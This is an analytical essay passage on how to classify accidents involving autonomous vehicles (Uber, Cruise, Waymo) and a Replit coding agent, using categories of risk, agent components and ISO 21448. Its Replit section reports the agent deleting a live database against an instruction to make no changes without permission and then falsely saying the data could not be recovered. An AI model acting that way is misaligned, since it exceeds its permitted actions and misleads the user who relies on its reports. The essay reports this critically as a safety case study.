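Nobody can estimate the benefit of the safeguards well, but a designer can compare how much they reduce performance when nothing goes wrong. A switch that brakes for solid objects has almost no effect on performance on a clear path. In Plaut's test, the instruction to quit when in doubt barely reduced the language models' helpfulness. Splitting a fleet equally between the robot's two routes, a form of 1/N, loses an average of 0.5 per trip if the short route is worth 5. It also keeps half the deliveries moving if something unforeseen closes one route. Sending every robot by the long route loses twice as much and leaves the whole fleet exposed to a barrier there.

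## What accidents with deployed systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems and simulations, in which researchers decide beforehand what will go wrong. Nobody decides this on public roads, where investigators have examined a few accidents closely enough to ask which kind of risk caused the harm. The answer depends on whether "the model" means the agent's or its designers', and on how much detail one uses to describe it.

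### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Braking as hard as its software allowed, it would have needed about 90 feet to stop once the brakes took hold.

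| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
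| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

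The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard when doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at the software's limit from the start of the emergency would have cut that to under 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

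Whether the collision was an unmodelled risk or a model error depends on how one describes the model. It was an unmodelled risk in terms of the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian, because crossing away from a crosswalk was not among them. It was a model error in terms of positions on the road, because the software could represent a person everywhere the pedestrian walked but wrongly predicted where she would be next. Uber later addressed both the missing goal and the lost history, and in its simulation the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation used both changes together, so it doesn't show which problem mattered more.

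For Uber, a pedestrian in the road was a known risk. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that entered the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but that plan also contained a model error, because it overestimated how attentive people remain while watching a machine that usually works. The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing factor.

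Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variants of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. A second human operator might also have helped, but Uber had stopped using one a few months earlier.

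### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that both reports had left outside their scope.

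The taxi did two separate kinds of harm. Before the first impact, it was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. This is a structural model error, because the model included both the pedestrian and the Nissan but lacked a connection between them. If "a person thrown in from the next lane" counts as a state in its own right, then the error was a missing state instead.

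The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that instant would have just avoided contact, but the taxi issued the command half a second later. Exponent's engineers concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman examines the taxi's behavior before she landed there. It had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time, and it did not slow down when traffic trapped her in the next lane.

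The dragging came from a chain of wrong inferences after the impact:

1. Just before contact, the taxi's laser sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
2. The collision detector therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, although she was in front of it.
3. For a frontal impact the software would have made an emergency stop. For this one, it chose to pull over out of traffic.
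4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map ruled out its position as a stopping place.
5. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and reached 7.7 mph with her underneath.
6. Her body held back a wheel. A monitor that compared wheel speeds registered a fault, and the taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

Steps 2 and 4 are clear model errors. The software could represent both front and side impacts but picked the wrong one. Its trouble recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. There may also have been an unmodelled risk, if the software had no way to represent a person under the car. In that case, classifying the impact correctly would have prevented this injury without fixing that limitation. A camera showed her legs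 throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The published analysis does not establish whether the software could represent a person under the car, because redactions cover much of the collision detector's design.

It is also hard to say which risks the designers had identified, because adding detail to an accident's description can make it look unforeseeable. Koopman reports that Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence, including the second car and the throw across a lane, was very unusual. But a planner needed only a much coarser description, that the taxi had hit somebody and had not located her, and that is an ordinary emergency.

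Hindsight also changes the standard for judging a system. Koopman notes that Exponent's analysis variously compares the taxi with a very capable machine, an immature one and a human driver. What the model should have contained depends on which comparison is used.

The pullover was itself a fallback, meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable stop, which does not guarantee minimal risk. A rule to stay still after any collision until a person has checked would have prevented the dragging, whatever the taxi inferred about the impact. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then. The rule would leave stationary cars blocking the road, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis influenced the design. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator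 NHTSA, records that Cruise told the agency the taxi would have remained stationary with the new software.

The wheel-speed monitor did not represent pedestrians, but it did act, and without it the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the taxis from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus and moved the taxi to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.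 Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The taxi's failure was a model error, because its software accounted for school buses and the possibility of obstructing one but misjudged the obstruction. One could instead attribute the failure to misspecified goals, which Dietterich lists separately from model errors, because the remedy stopped the taxi from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

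Uber had thought of the hazard in Tempe, but its car's software didn't include it. Waymo's software, by contrast, had all the relevant elements, but its engineers apparently hadn't foreseen how they would combine. The feature had caused no such trouble before the release, and Waymo's staff found the cause only while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. An anomaly detector would probably not have helped, because a school bus is a familiar sight. A fixed rule against moving while the stop arm is out would have helped, and monitoring did help. The first known event was on 22 September, and Waymo began to install the fix on 5 November.

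Other Waymo recalls show that even the company that holds the logs can find it hard to classify a failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers real cases similar to the delivery robot's barrier. Over two years, Waymo's taxis had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them either to how the taxis detected the object or to how they responded. It had already identified such barriers as a weakness, so they were on the designers' list. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers taxis that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo says they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a fault in weighing known dangers, and the second could mean that the hazard was missing from the list.

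Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a third, clearer case. A taxi on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The taxi's model included the hazard, but the taxi responded wrongly. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its taxis off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which protects them even if they are no better at judging flood water.

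### A deleted database

Software agents have also caused damage at work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that this should never have been possible and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

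A language model can describe a live database, an order to leave it alone and the loss from deleting it, so the agent's false statement about recovery was a model error. The deletion was also a model error if the agent mistook the live database for a disposable copy, but if it had represented the situation correctly, the fault lay in its choice of action. Calling the deletion an unmodelled risk would require showing that nothing in the information available to the agent marked the data as live. The agent gave Lemkin an explanation, but a language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it issued a command.

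Software engineers knew this danger well, and separating test data from live data is a long-standing precaution against it. Whichever of these explanations is correct, an agent without permission to delete live data could not have deleted it. The written instruction was a much weaker safeguard because it relied on the agent to follow it.

### Splitting an agent's risk by component

An accident often needs more than one label. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes checking an agent in stages, each of which can fail separately. The agent turns observations into beliefs about the state of the world, beliefs into forecasts, and forecasts into actions, which produce some value for its owner. The last column below applies Dixon's categories to the accidents.

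| Component | What can go wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| State space | The list of states omits or merges things that matter | No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk (Uber) |
| Filtering | The agent infers the wrong state from its observations | A side impact instead of a frontal one (Cruise) |
| Forecast | The agent predicts badly from its beliefs | The school bus is waiting for the taxi to move (Waymo) |
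| Policy | The agent chooses badly, given its forecasts | A one-second wait before braking (Uber) |
| Utility | The agent's goal differs from its owner's | Clearing the way ranks above staying put (Waymo) |
| Parameters | A numerical setting is wrong | The limit on how hard the car may brake (Uber) |

State-space risk corresponds closely to unmodelled risk, but it also includes states that are defined too coarsely. Filtering and forecast risk are forms of model error. Policy and utility risk fall outside the three categories of known risk, unmodelled risk and model error, which helps explain why the Waymo recalls do not fit neatly into those categories. Dixon considers the state space the first thing to check, because better calibration or forecasting cannot add missing states.

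Dixon also writes the total risk as a sum of the errors at each stage, leaving out parameters. This seems less useful, because an error about the state of the road and an error in the goal have no common unit. The errors in Tempe also didn't simply add up. If the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions, or if Volvo's automatic braking had been enabled, the other faults might have done no harm.

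Dixon tested the scheme on an agent that manages a portfolio of shares, bonds and gold, using market data from June 2024 to June 2026. A language model read the data and assigned probabilities to five states of the economy. It gave "Crisis" an average probability of 55%, but only about 33% of the periods qualified as that state. It gave "AI Boom" 7%, compared with about 28% of the periods. The actual percentages are approximate because Dixon had to infer the state of the economy in each period from later returns.

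Dixon suspects that the "Crisis" state had absorbed several kinds of uncertainty, which would be a fault in the state space. But a language model that interprets ordinary market data too pessimistically would produce the same gap even with a perfect list of states, and that would be a filtering fault. Separating the components narrows the search for the fault but doesn't always identify it. It can still reveal faults that good results hide. The agent had the highest Sharpe ratio of the six strategies tested despite its poor beliefs, 1.68 against 1.26 for equal shares, though equal shares earned more.

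### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers harm from systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate for some situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 fits the Cruise accident better because Exponent found no hardware or software failure that could have contributed to it, and Koopman cites the standard for this reason.

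The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, often described as known or unknown and safe or unsafe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The system handles it, and developers have shown this | Developers know that the system may cause harm |
| Unknown | The system would handle it, though nobody has checked | The system would cause harm, and nobody knows |

"Known" here means known to the developers. The pedestrian in Tempe belongs in the known unsafe area, even though the car's software had no suitable goal to assign to her. The school buses were in the unknown unsafe area until Waymo's engineers found the cause. A scenario may therefore be unknown in the standard's sense even if the agent's own model includes everything in it.

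For a known unsafe scenario, developers change the design or restrict where the system operates, then test the result. They can't test a scenario that nobody has identified, so for unknown unsafe scenarios the standard calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Developers set a criterion for acceptable risk, perhaps based on accident rates among human drivers, and turn it into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. To meet the target, they can combine long road tests, simulations with randomised conditions and deliberate searches for difficult situations. After release, they must keep watching for scenarios they missed.

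If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a developer therefore needs about 300 million miles without one.

Suppose an unknown danger on the delivery robot's short route would cause a loss of 5,000, as the barrier did. The short route is otherwise better by 1 a trip, so it remains better only if the danger causes this loss on fewer than one trip in 5,000. Showing this takes about 15,000 trips without such a loss. As with De Morgan's rule, the owner doesn't have to know what the danger is but does have to assume the size of the loss.

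The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's August release made its taxis unsafe in a scenario they had been handling, so earlier miles were evidence about different software. A clean record also puts an upper bound only on the total rate of harm from unknown scenarios, not on how many of them there are.

### What a few accidents cannot show

In the cases above, model error contributed to most of the harm, and people had usually thought of the danger even when the agent's model did not include it. This is encouraging because a company can act on what its staff already know. But the cases are not a reliable guide to proportions among all accidents. Even if four accidents drawn at random had all involved model error, the true share could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level.

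These accidents are a biased sample, because investigators spend their time on severe or puzzling cases and look for something to fix. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. A collection of major investigations leaves out such events, some of which may have been just bad luck.

Bad luck is also difficult to recognise in a single accident, because a model error can lead to the same collision. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) describes a Waymo taxi hitting a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo. If the taxi's software had put the right probability on a child running out, and its speed was sensible given that probability, this was a known risk. It was a model error if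 the software used the probability for an ordinary street, although it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

Estimating an accident rate requires a count of harmless encounters as well as accidents. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's vehicles and pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injury. Cruise had described the October accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The two injury counts may cover different periods or use different definitions. If Cruise's figure is accepted, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. Dividing so few injuries among three kinds of risk would leave almost no data for estimating the rate of each.

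A useful count of accidents by kind of risk would also have to include near misses, and the investigators would need to agree beforehand whose model they were classifying and in how much detail. Otherwise, two careful investigators could accept every fact in the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash and still assign it to different kinds of risk.
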